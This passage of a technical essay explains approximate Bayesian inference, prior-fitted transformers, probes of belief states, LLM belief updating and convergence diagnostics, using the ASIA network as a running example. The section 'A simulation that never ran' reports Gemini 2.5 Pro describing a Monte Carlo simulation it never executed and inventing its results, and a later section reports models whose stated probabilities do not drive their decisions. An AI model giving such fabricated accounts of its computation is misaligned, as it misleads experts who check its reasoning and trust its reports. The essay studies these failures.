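The network could output the right number for any one row, so all of the error is amortisation gap. Nearly all of it falls on the last row, where its answer is about 850 times too low. Only one simulated patient in 4,800 is in that row, so the mistake adds less than 0.0001 to the average penalty. But on a ward where everyone has tuberculosis, one patient in 50 would get this answer.

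A larger network could represent the interaction between the findings and close the gap. Its training data would still contain few examples of rare evidence, and training doesn't constrain the output for evidence that the simulator never produces. Likelihood weighting also performs poorly on unusual evidence, but it does a new calculation for each patient and can report a low effective sample size. By default, a trained network returns a number as quickly as usual, with no warning.

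### Prior-fitted networks

ASIA's probability tables are known in advance, but often the user has only records of past cases. Samuel Müller and colleagues proposed *prior-fitted networks* for such cases in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of its input. To train it, they draw a possible model of the world from a prior, simulate a small dataset from that model, and show the transformer all of the data except one outcome, which it has to predict. The user can later enter, say, the records of 50 real patients and the X-ray of a 51st, and get a prediction for that patient in one pass through the network.

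The ideal prediction averages over every model in the prior, weighting each by its posterior probability given the records. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* reports approximating this average orders of magnitude faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo or variational inference for Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. It treats training as a separate step. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the method as moving computation from the time of the query to a single earlier phase. The method therefore saves the most computation when many users share one prior.

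A prediction for the 51st patient doesn't show what the transformer inferred from the first 50. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to sample from the posterior over a model's own quantities, such as regression coefficients. It added a continuous normalising flow, which gradually turns random noise into samples, and found the samples similar in quality to those from the best conventional methods on real datasets. A doctor could use them to see how strongly smoking appears to raise the risk of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is, but not how the transformer derived it from the records.

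Researchers can measure the remaining error when the prior is simple enough for an exact calculation. *Universal priors* (2026) used priors containing only 2, 5 or 10 possible distributions. It deliberately chose problems on which even the exact Bayesian estimate makes sizeable errors, and found that the transformer's distance from that estimate was small by comparison. But *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that transformers matched the exact prediction less closely as the number of dimensions or of components in the prior increased. The exact answer is also harder to compute on such problems, so tests that need it tend to use easier ones and probably make the method look better than it is.

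### Looking for beliefs inside a transformer

Variable elimination on ASIA produces intermediate numbers such as 0.0104, the share of patients with tuberculosis. A neural network also produces intermediate numbers, called *activations*, but without labels for what they represent. The network is fast because the calculation has been moved into its weights, which nobody designed to be readable. Several groups have tried to recover the calculation by training small transformers on problems with a known posterior and looking for that posterior in the activations.

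*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. One of them, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. The state stays the same 90% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two. Each state produces its own symbol 85% of the time and each of the others 7.5% of the time.

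An observer who starts with no information and sees the letter A should assign 85% probability to the process being in state A. Allowing for a possible change of state lowers this to 77.3%. If the next letter is B, Bayes' rule gives 35.5% for A, 59.3% for B and 5.2% for C. These three numbers are the *belief state*, the exact posterior given the letters so far. They add up to 100%, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and plotting the belief states for all possible sequences gives a fractal.

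The transformer was trained only on sequences of letters, to predict the next letter. Shai and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the belief state from the 64 activations at its last layer, and the predictions formed the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually as the transformer was trained. It remained when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the sequences.

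A second process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol. Recovering the beliefs in this case required combining the activations from all the layers. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information that was unnecessary for predicting the next symbol but might be useful for later predictions.

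This evidence is correlational. Shai and colleagues wrote that they had not directly tested whether the transformer uses these representations to update beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends the theory to predict the activations at intermediate points and explain what attention contributes to them.

### Changing the belief and watching the output

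Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, intervened on Shai and colleagues' own Mess3 transformer. They changed its activations so as to move the belief from one part of the triangle to another, and checked whether the next-letter probabilities changed as they should. They compared three ways of choosing which activations to change:

| Method | Squared error when reading the belief | Squared error when changing it |
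|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for changes that have the right effect | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the belief best, but changing what it read had almost no effect on the output. The reason is in the formula for the weight that regression gives to each independent direction of variation in the activations:

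weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. A penalty of 0.1 changes them to 0.45 and 0.01. In the Mess3 transformer, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight.

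Testing the regression on new data didn't reveal the problem, because ordinary regression still read the belief about ten times as accurately as the penalised version, even though it had no effect on the output. So the sharpest picture of the fractal came largely from activations that the transformer does not use. The two methods that worked gave visibly distorted versions of the triangle.

The successful interventions are better evidence that something like the belief state affects the prediction. But they took place just before the output, and in Mess3 each belief state implies a different next-letter prediction, so a change that produces the right prediction also produces the right belief state. The interventions also do not show how the earlier layers calculated the belief state.

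### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tried to identify the steps a transformer takes to calculate a posterior. They built "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks with a known exact posterior and too many possibilities to memorise. In one, the transformer sees examples from a random code that pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. After 16 pairs, the exact posterior for a new input gives 25% to each of the four unused outputs. In another, the transformer tracks the state of a five-state hidden Markov model, whose rules change with each sequence and are given at the start of the input.

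Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the difference in entropy, or uncertainty, between the transformer's answer and the exact one. The average difference was 0.003 bits for the code and 0.000075 bits for the hidden Markov model, compared with 1.85 and 0.41 bits for networks of the same size without attention. Two different answers can have the same entropy, as 5.5% and 94.5% probabilities of lung cancer do, but the KL divergences were also below 0.001 nats. Agarwal and colleagues say the difference for the code is smaller than single-precision rounding error. It is actually thousands of times larger, though the transformer is still very accurate.

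On sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training, the transformer's error for the hidden Markov model rose to 0.029 bits, which is still small but about 380 times the error at the training length. The error grew smoothly instead of jumping at the training length, which Agarwal and colleagues take as evidence that the transformer learned a general procedure.

They describe that procedure in three stages. The first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers narrow attention to the hypotheses that still fit, and the last layers refine the uncertainty. The evidence for what each stage represents is mostly correlational. For instance, activations late in the network lie along a curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior.

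They also found that removing any one layer made the error on the code more than ten times as large, and that removing one particular attention head (a component that selects information from the input) in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other head. This shows that these parts are necessary, but not that they do the job the three-stage account assigns to them.

### From small transformers to language models

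Agarwal and colleagues later looked for the same patterns in existing language models. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), they gave the models up to eight words labelled as positive or negative, followed by a new word. Natural language has no known exact posterior, so they chose their own reference, the posterior from a simple formula for estimating an unknown proportion.

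In several models, they found a direction in the activations that tracked uncertainty. When they removed it from five layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model, the direction's correlation with uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of the model's probabilities changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction slightly improved that accuracy. They concluded that the direction is a "representational trace" of inference and does not carry it out. An observer could perhaps use the direction to monitor the model's uncertainty, but not to explain its answers.

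Other tests on language models have had mixed results. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences from hidden Markov models, recovered the exact belief by linear regression, and replaced the corresponding activations. This steered the output as expected in some settings. In OLMo-2-1B, however, the belief was easy to read, but replacing it had no effect, even when the researchers replaced all the activations at that point.

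It may also be possible to read a belief accurately from a model's activations even if the model has not learned how the hidden states follow one another. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring, and compared its activations with an ideal observer's posterior. A control model trained on all eight states, but not the ring, scored only about 0.08 lower in R². Either model can identify a state after enough text from it, so most of the score does not depend on knowing the transitions between states.

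Researchers have started to include such controls in their tests. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares language models with predictors that use only the last few symbols, because these can predict well without tracking a belief. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) requires that a proposed set of internal states predict transitions in new data and that intervening on them have the right effects.

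### The Scientist AI proposal

Another approach is to leave the neural network opaque but give it a readable theory to reason from. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed this as part of the *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain the world and answer questions but not pursue goals. It would have two parts:

- A *world model* would generate theories about causes and effects, each with a posterior probability. Every extra bit in a theory's description would halve its prior, so short theories that fit the data would come out ahead.
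- An *inference machine*, which is a neural network, would answer questions by approximating the average prediction of all the theories. Most of its training data could come from simulating the theories, much as a network can learn from simulated ASIA patients.

Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because they would be compact and break complicated systems into simple mechanisms, as human science does. But a very compressed formula can be harder to follow than a longer one.

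A readable theory does not make the inference readable. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go, whose rules fit on one page although playing well requires a large neural network. ASIA is a smaller example. Suppose the theory is ASIA and the inference machine is the points network described above. A doctor could check every probability in the theory and find nothing wrong, but the machine would still give a patient with tuberculosis and a normal X-ray a 0.006% chance of lung cancer.

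Bengio and colleagues accept that the machine's direct answers "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the machine to a physicist who knows the mechanism behind flowing water but in daily life relies on quick, intuitive approximations that she may not be able to put into words. To address this, they would let users ask for more and more detail about any part of the machine's justification. They would also require the statements in an explanation to be probable when taken together.

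Questioning could catch the error in the example. If the doctor asks about the same patient with an abnormal X-ray, the answer jumps to 5.6%. Under the theory, the X-ray cannot matter once tuberculosis is confirmed, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong. But she has to think of the right question, and in a large theory she may be unable to work out what the answers should be. The explanations would also come from a neural network and might not describe how it reached its answer, so questioning would improve scrutability more than faithfulness.

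Errors in the unreadable inference machine could also affect which theories a user gets to read. To score a theory, the system must estimate how probable the data would be if the theory were true, and it may need the inference machine to do so. Bengio and colleagues expect the machine to underrate theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. They see this as partly useful, since it would favour chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules.

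More computation should bring the system's answers closer to the correct probabilities, because these are the unique solution to the training objective, except for questions with contradictory assumptions. With limited computation, the system could still miss a good theory entirely. Bengio and colleagues suggested giving it all existing scientific theories as candidates and putting confidence intervals around its answers. They acknowledged that the methods for generating theories had worked only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for fairly small networks to write. Later in 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

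## Language models that update beliefs in words

A language model can write out an argument before it answers, so a doctor can at least read how it supposedly reached a probability. Suppose she describes the ASIA clinic and asks about a smoker with an abnormal X-ray. The model might write these steps:

1. The patient either has lung cancer or does not, and 10% of smokers do.
2. An abnormal X-ray has a probability of 98% with cancer and about 6% without, allowing for tuberculosis and false alarms.
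3. Multiplying gives 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098 for cancer and 0.90 × 0.06 = 0.054 against.
4. The probability of cancer is 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.054), or about 64%.

This text can be part of the calculation. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the ones after it, so the 0.098 in step 3 is available in step 4. Writing the steps out gives the model more computation and a place to store intermediate results. The inference becomes approximate when the model omits a hypothesis, guesses a probability it was not given, or makes an arithmetic error. Omitting tuberculosis here would raise the answer to 68.5%. However, the model generates the final number in the same way as every other token, so that number is not guaranteed to follow from the lines above it.

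Researchers have tried three designs. The model can do the whole update in its own text, as in this example. It can supply hypotheses and probabilities, which ordinary code then combines using Bayes' rule. Or it can write an inference program, run it and report the output.

### Letting code combine the model's judgments

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used code to help language models ask better questions in games such as 20 Questions. When the models updated their beliefs in text alone, even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers, and it settled on a few candidates too soon. Both problems got worse as the game went on. BED-LLM therefore repeats these steps:

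1. The model proposes a varied list of candidates, such as famous people, that fit the answers so far.
2. The model estimates how probable each recorded answer would be for each candidate. The code discards any candidate that makes an answer too improbable and gives the rest equal probability.
3. The model proposes several questions and estimates the probability of each possible answer for each candidate.
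4. The code asks the question with the largest expected information gain.

A question's expected information gain is the uncertainty about its answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the right candidate. In Choudhury and colleagues' illustration, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the answer would be almost as uncertain even if we knew who the person was.

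BED-LLM raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply asking the model to play. A user can read the list of candidates and check why the code chose a question. The model's individual estimates remain unexplained, but each one is a narrow claim that a person can dispute.

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly to choose between two outcomes. The model lists factors that bear on the choice and estimates the probability of one outcome given each factor. Naive Bayes then combines these probabilities as though the factors were independent. If the probability is 70% given each of three factors, the combined probability is 92.7%. But if all three factors describe the same fact in different words, it should still be 70%.

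To reduce this double counting, ANCHOR has the model group related factors under a hidden cause, and the code builds a small Bayesian network from the groups. If the hidden cause is present 80% of the time under one outcome and 20% under the other, the same three factors give 75.6%. ANCHOR averages the network's answer with that of naive Bayes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tests whether a model makes the same mistake when it combines the evidence itself. It tells the model which reports share a source and compares the model's answer with the exact posterior.

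ANCHOR also uses the probability of an outcome given a factor in place of the probability of the factor given the outcome. This is harmless for naive Bayes if the outcomes start out equally likely, as ANCHOR assumes, but it would be dangerous in medicine. In ASIA, the probability of cancer is 48.9% given an abnormal X-ray and 10% given smoking. Multiplying these as ANCHOR does would give a smoker with an abnormal X-ray a 9.6% probability of cancer, when the correct figure is 64.6%. Both inputs already include the low base rate of cancer, so the calculation counts it twice.

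In *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025), a language model writes complete statistical models. Domke gives the example of a user who has recorded the weather for 22 days, 8 of them rainy, and wants to know whether it will rain the next day. The weather switched between rainy and dry only four times, and it rained on the last three days.

One statistical model treats the days as independent and predicts rain with a probability of 37.5%. Another assumes that each day tends to repeat the day before and predicts 78.3%. Both figures assume that every value of the unknown rate is equally likely in advance. The plain average of the two predictions is 57.9%. But the second model makes the recorded sequence about 28 times as probable as the first does, and weighting the predictions in that ratio gives 76.9%.

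Domke did this on a larger scale. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, wrote 1,024 statistical models for the rain problem, of which 960 ran. The program used Markov chain Monte Carlo to get a prediction from each, and a variational lower bound to estimate how well each fitted the data. The plain average of the predictions was 57.3%, and the weighted average, which one model dominated, was 79.3%. A statistician could read that model in full, but she would have to trust that the estimated weights favoured the right one. The method also depends on the language model writing at least one good candidate. In a harder problem, about the density of gold along a rod, only 1.2% of the candidates ran for the smaller dataset and 0.4% for the larger. Weighting had little obvious benefit in two other problems, on opinion polls and city temperatures.

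### Bets that expose inconsistent beliefs

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked whether newer language models still need code to update their beliefs. They first checked whether the probabilities in the models' answers obey the laws of probability.

They used *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. In one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In another, it gave a 55% probability that someone who is not a Democrat would win. Someone who accepted both figures would pay a total of $1.05 for two contracts, one on each outcome. Exactly one of them would pay out $1, so the buyer would lose five cents.

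Filbry and colleagues tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

- An event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 100%.
- A more demanding event cannot be more probable. Gemini broke this rule by giving 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region and 80% to it controlling at least 75%.
- Rewording a question must not change the answer. Gemini put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, and the chance of a death toll in "four figures" at 10%.

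They tested Google's Gemini, its smaller open model Gemma 4 31B, and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question had its own conversation, almost every model broke every rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the related questions came in one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one.

The first result probably exaggerates the problem. The models' answers were partly random, and Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, so asking an identical question twice could have produced a violation. One of the reworded pairs was also not quite equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The second result may overstate the models' consistency, because when its earlier answer of 50% is in the conversation, a model only has to subtract it from 100%. The separate conversations are more realistic for a doctor, who could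 ask about cancer on Monday and about its absence on Tuesday, and get plausible explanations for two probabilities that cannot both be right.

### Guessing animals and identifying proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested how well models update on a series of findings. In 20 Questions, the model had up to 20 questions to identify each of 40 animals. After each answer, it estimated how well every candidate fitted all the answers so far. They computed the reference posterior by multiplying the model's own probabilities for the individual answers. This comparison tests only consistency, so a model that wrongly classed dolphins as fish could still pass.

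The other test, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that does not depend on the model's beliefs. It used five invented worlds, each with eight proteins that had made-up names. Each protein was the right answer once, which again made 40 runs. The prompt gave the model the prior and the probability distribution of every measurement. The model could run up to six experiments.

In a small example with four proteins, an experiment measures a value of −1.47. Under the stated distributions, this value has a density of 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein and 0.012 for one called Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two. The proteins have equal prior probabilities, so the exact posterior is 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. When Gemma 4 31B had to answer immediately, it gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It ranked the proteins correctly, but its odds were under 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1.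 When it could write out its reasoning first, it got both figures exactly right.

The full tests showed the same pattern. Filbry and colleagues ran five open models without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6. All five diverged widely from Bayes' rule after a few findings. The researchers also compared each model with a program that followed Bayes' rule exactly and chose its own experiments. By the end of both tests, the models' probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below the program's. In 20 Questions, the weaker models' probability fell close to zero.

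The three newer models, the two Gemmas and Qwen 3.6, could also reason before answering, and this removed most of the gap. On this version of ProteinWorld, their answers were almost exact however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact program did. In 20 Questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The remaining mistakes on ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors and cases where the model ran out of space before finishing.

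The reasoning was also much longer than necessary. After reaching the correct posterior, the models kept rechecking their arithmetic for thousands of tokens, so a reader has to find the four lines that matter before she can check them.

Filbry and colleagues also repeated the comparison with BED-LLM, giving the three newer models one prompt that described the whole procedure for them to carry out in their own reasoning. The models matched and sometimes outperformed BED-LLM, so the code no longer improved performance in this game. But the code still produced a list of candidates that a person could inspect. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs for that reason and for consistency between conversations.

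### A simulation that never ran

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, a protein's properties depend on one another in complicated ways, so no formula gives the posterior. The usual approach is Monte Carlo estimation, which averages over many random draws. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version with and without the ability to run code. The table shows its answers for one example with four proteins, including when it was instructed not to simulate.

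| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly, recognised that no formula would work, and chose Monte Carlo estimation. It then described drawing samples and averaging them, and reported results. But it could not run a simulation, so it invented the numbers. It assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%.

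When the prompt ruled out simulation, Gemini actually reasoned from the average properties of each protein, but too crudely. It ignored how much individual proteins vary around their average, so it gave zero probability to two proteins that together had 42%. A zero is especially harmful because no later evidence can raise it. This shows in the KL divergence, which is 4.9 for these answers and 1.1 for the invented ones when calculated from the table with each zero replaced by one in a million, as Filbry and colleagues do.

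When Gemini could use code, it wrote a program that drew a million random examples of each protein, and the divergence fell to about 0.001. Over the full set of runs, Gemini matched the reference closely and identified proteins as well as the exact program did. Filbry and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to sampling noise. But both calculations used at least 30,000 draws per protein, which should keep the noise to a few tenths of a percentage point. The 1.4-point gap for Luminase therefore probably has another cause.

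The invented simulation is a clear case of an unfaithful explanation, one that does not describe the computation behind the answer. The explanation is easy to read and correct about the method, so an expert who checked the reasoning would approve of the setup and the choice of method, and would trust the answer more than if Gemini had given no explanation. But Gemini never ran the simulation, and the expert cannot find that out by reading the explanation.

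Running real code fixes this problem. The program and its output exist separately from the model's description of them, so the expert can read the program, run it again and compare the results. She still doesn't learn why the model chose that program, but she can check the posterior without knowing.

This evidence comes from close reading of a few examples. Google also provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so Filbry and colleagues could not see the original text. Not all models behave this way. Gemma 4 31B identified that it could not run code and immediately did a rough calculation instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may invent results less often.

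### Why other tests give different results

Other researchers have found models to be anything from nearly Bayesian to badly inconsistent. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they asked, how they asked it and which models they used.

The order of the questions can change a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. Each model was asked 420 times how likely that person was to be the doctor, and on average the answers were close to what Bayes' rule required. But in at least 99% of trials, the models also put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes it certain that the person who operated is the doctor. When Claude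 gave this figure first, its posterior was 100% all 210 times. When it gave the posterior first, the median was 95%, which contradicts the figures it then gave.

Results also depend on where the probabilities come from. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian updating. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' own probabilities were wrong.

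ASIA shows how this can happen. A model that used the mistyped false-alarm rate from the earlier example (0.5% instead of 5%) would reach 79% by exact updating. A rule that applied only two-thirds of the shift in log-odds would give 49%, which is almost exactly right. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplies the correct probabilities, so any departure from Bayes' rule can only make the expected result worse. The two papers don't contradict each other, because exact updating is best when the inputs are right, and a doctor who asks a model about a real patient usually doesn't supply the inputs.

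In poker, a player has to infer an opponent's cards from her bets as well as from the visible cards. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 probability estimates from Llama 3.1 70B and found that they were closer to the posterior based on the cards alone than to the one that also used the betting. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that extended reasoning greatly improved how models drew conclusions from evidence, but only slightly improved how they chose what to observe next.

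Larger models tend to update beliefs better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models updated more coherently, even before any training to follow instructions. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026), which covered seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were also better at accumulating evidence, but this did not reliably lead to better predictions.

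### Teaching a model to imitate Bayes' rule

Another way to improve a model's updates is to train it on examples of good ones. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated flight-booking task. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, but does not reveal them. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user wanted. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program can keep an exact posterior over all of them.

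That program's accuracy on new flights rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Most of the language models barely improved after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, rose from 45% to 51%. Human volunteers rose from 39% to 47%. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

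Qiu, Sha and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. The first used examples from an assistant that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The second used examples from the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
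|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian guesses were better training examples than the all-knowing assistant's answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong, probably because they always follow from what the assistant has seen. If a user has picked one flight that was both cheap and direct, an assistant with no other information cannot tell which feature mattered. The all-knowing assistant recommends the right flight anyway, so a model that imitates it learns from answers that the evidence doesn't support. Training on the Bayesian guesses also improved hotel recommendations and online shopping with real products, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write.

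This is another example of amortised inference. The trained model recommends a flight without describing the user's preferences. It agreed with the Bayesian program about 80% of the time, but a user who wanted to know why it chose a flight would learn more from the program, which can list the sets of preferences to which it still assigns high probability.

### When the stated probability does not drive the decision

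A stated probability can also be unfaithful if the model does not use it to decide what to recommend. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by asking separately for a probability and for a decision with known costs.

Suppose a missed lung cancer counts as a loss of 4 and an unnecessary biopsy as a loss of 1. A biopsy is then the better choice whenever the probability of cancer is above 20%. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray, the exact probability is 48.9%, so the expected loss is 0.51 with a biopsy and 1.96 without. Suppose a model reports a probability of 10% but recommends a biopsy. Acting on the 10% would have added 1.4 to the expected loss, an increase Sun and colleagues call the *belief loss*. The recommendation avoids this increase, so the other part of their measure, the *optimisation residual*,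 is −1.4, and the total is zero. The model would get a perfect score on a test of decisions alone, even though its recommendation contradicts the probability a doctor would read as the reason for it.

On simple problems, several recent models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no errors in either part. As the number of relevant features rose to three and then five, errors appeared, mostly in the beliefs. Some of these errors may have come from different but reasonable assumptions about how the features combine, which the prompt did not specify.

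Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also had trouble turning probabilities into decisions. Even when the prompt included the probability, the model chose the action it implied only 87% to 90% of the time. With reasoning, it chose that action reliably. Sun and colleagues conclude that when its decisions still disagreed with its reported beliefs, the cause was probably not an inability to weigh the costs.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also tests whether a model's stated beliefs can account for its actions, and whether those beliefs stay the same when the task changes. On a heart disease task, a GPT model's instability score was 0.145 in its minimal setting and 0.075 in its high setting. Given this instability and the invented simulation, a model's written reasoning is useful evidence about how it reached an answer but not a dependable record of the computation.

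Training can widen the gap between a model's stated beliefs and its decisions. Sun and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for accurate beliefs did not necessarily improve its decisions, and that rewarding only good decisions improved those decisions without a matching improvement in beliefs. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on requesting answers in the format used in training. A developer who rewards only good decisions could therefore produce a model that recommends biopsies for the right patients but gives doctors the wrong probability of cancer.

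## Checking the accuracy of an approximation

ASIA is small enough to solve exactly, so we know that the mean-field fit gives tuberculosis less than half its correct probability. On a network that needs approximation, the exact posterior isn't available for comparison. A user can still look for signs of error in the program's output or by testing the program on simulated cases where the truth is known.

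### R-hat

R-hat tests Markov chain Monte Carlo by comparing several chains that start from different places. If they have all reached the posterior, the pooled draws should vary about as much as the draws within a single chain. With N draws of some quantity from each chain:

W = average of the variances within the chains

B = N × variance of the chains' averages

R-hat = √[((N − 1)/N × W + B/N) / W]

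Software usually splits each chain in half first and treats the halves as separate chains, so that drift within a chain shows up as a difference between its halves.

In the faulty Gibbs sampler described earlier, two chains start from a healthy state and stay at 0% for lung cancer, while two start with lung cancer and settle at 84.8%. For the eight half-chains, W is 0.064 and B/N is 0.205, so R-hat is √(0.270/0.064), or about 2.05. A value near 1 would mean the chains agree.

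Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains and using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01. They found that R-hat can fall below the older limit of 1.1 well before the chains converge. They also recommend an effective sample size of at least 400, which is 50 for each half-chain.

Vehtari and colleagues also changed how R-hat is calculated. In one test, a chain had only a third of the variance of the other three, but the traditional R-hat stayed well under 1.1 because the chains' averages matched. The new version replaces each draw with its rank among all the draws, converted to a bell-curve scale, which keeps extreme values from hiding a disagreement between chains. It then repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, which exposes differences in spread, and reports the larger result.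 They acknowledge that their version can also fail.

### When every chain agrees and all are wrong

The faulty Gibbs sampler can pass this check and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a programmer starts all four chains from a patient with lung cancer, reasoning that cancer would explain the X-ray. All four then settle at 84.8%, although the exact answer is 48.9%. With 10,000 sweeps per chain, R-hat is about 1.003 and the effective sample size is over 1,000, so the output passes both tests.

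Random starting points don't necessarily help. Under the model's prior, 93.5% of patients have neither disease, so if the programmer draws the starting points from the prior, all four chains start with neither disease 76% of the time. Every draw is then "no", W is zero, and R-hat is undefined. A good R-hat therefore shows only that the chains give similar results for the region they have visited. The user has to choose starting points that differ in ways that matter, which takes some knowledge of where the posterior might be.

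### Pareto k-hat

A variational fit has no chains to compare. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed checking it by trying to correct it. The program draws cases z from the fitted distribution q and calculates an importance ratio for each:

r = P(z, x) / q(z)

If q matches the posterior, the ratios are all equal. If q gives some region far too little probability, the few draws that land there have very large ratios. The program fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest ratios (the top 95 of 1,000) and reports the curve's shape as k-hat. A larger k-hat means extreme ratios are more common.

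Yao and colleagues consider the fit close enough to the posterior when the Pareto k̂ diagnostic is below 0.5, imperfect but useful between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. The method's developers have since changed the upper limit to the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws. For 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.67.

For the mean-field fit to two normally distributed quantities, the true value of k equals their correlation. In the earlier example the correlation is 0.9, so k is 0.9 and the check rightly rejects the overconfident fit. But it also rejects the fit when someone needs only the averages, which the fit gets exactly right.

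An approximation can also pass this check and still be inaccurate. In the mean-field fit to ASIA, the largest ratio belongs to patients with only tuberculosis, whose exact probability is about four times the fitted one. Because the ratios are bounded, k cannot be positive, which is the best possible result. Yet the fit puts the probability of tuberculosis at 4.4% instead of 9.2%. Weighting each draw by its ratio restores the 9.2%, and 1,000 weighted draws are worth about 830 independent ones. A low k-hat means that this correction will work, but the uncorrected estimate can still be wrong.

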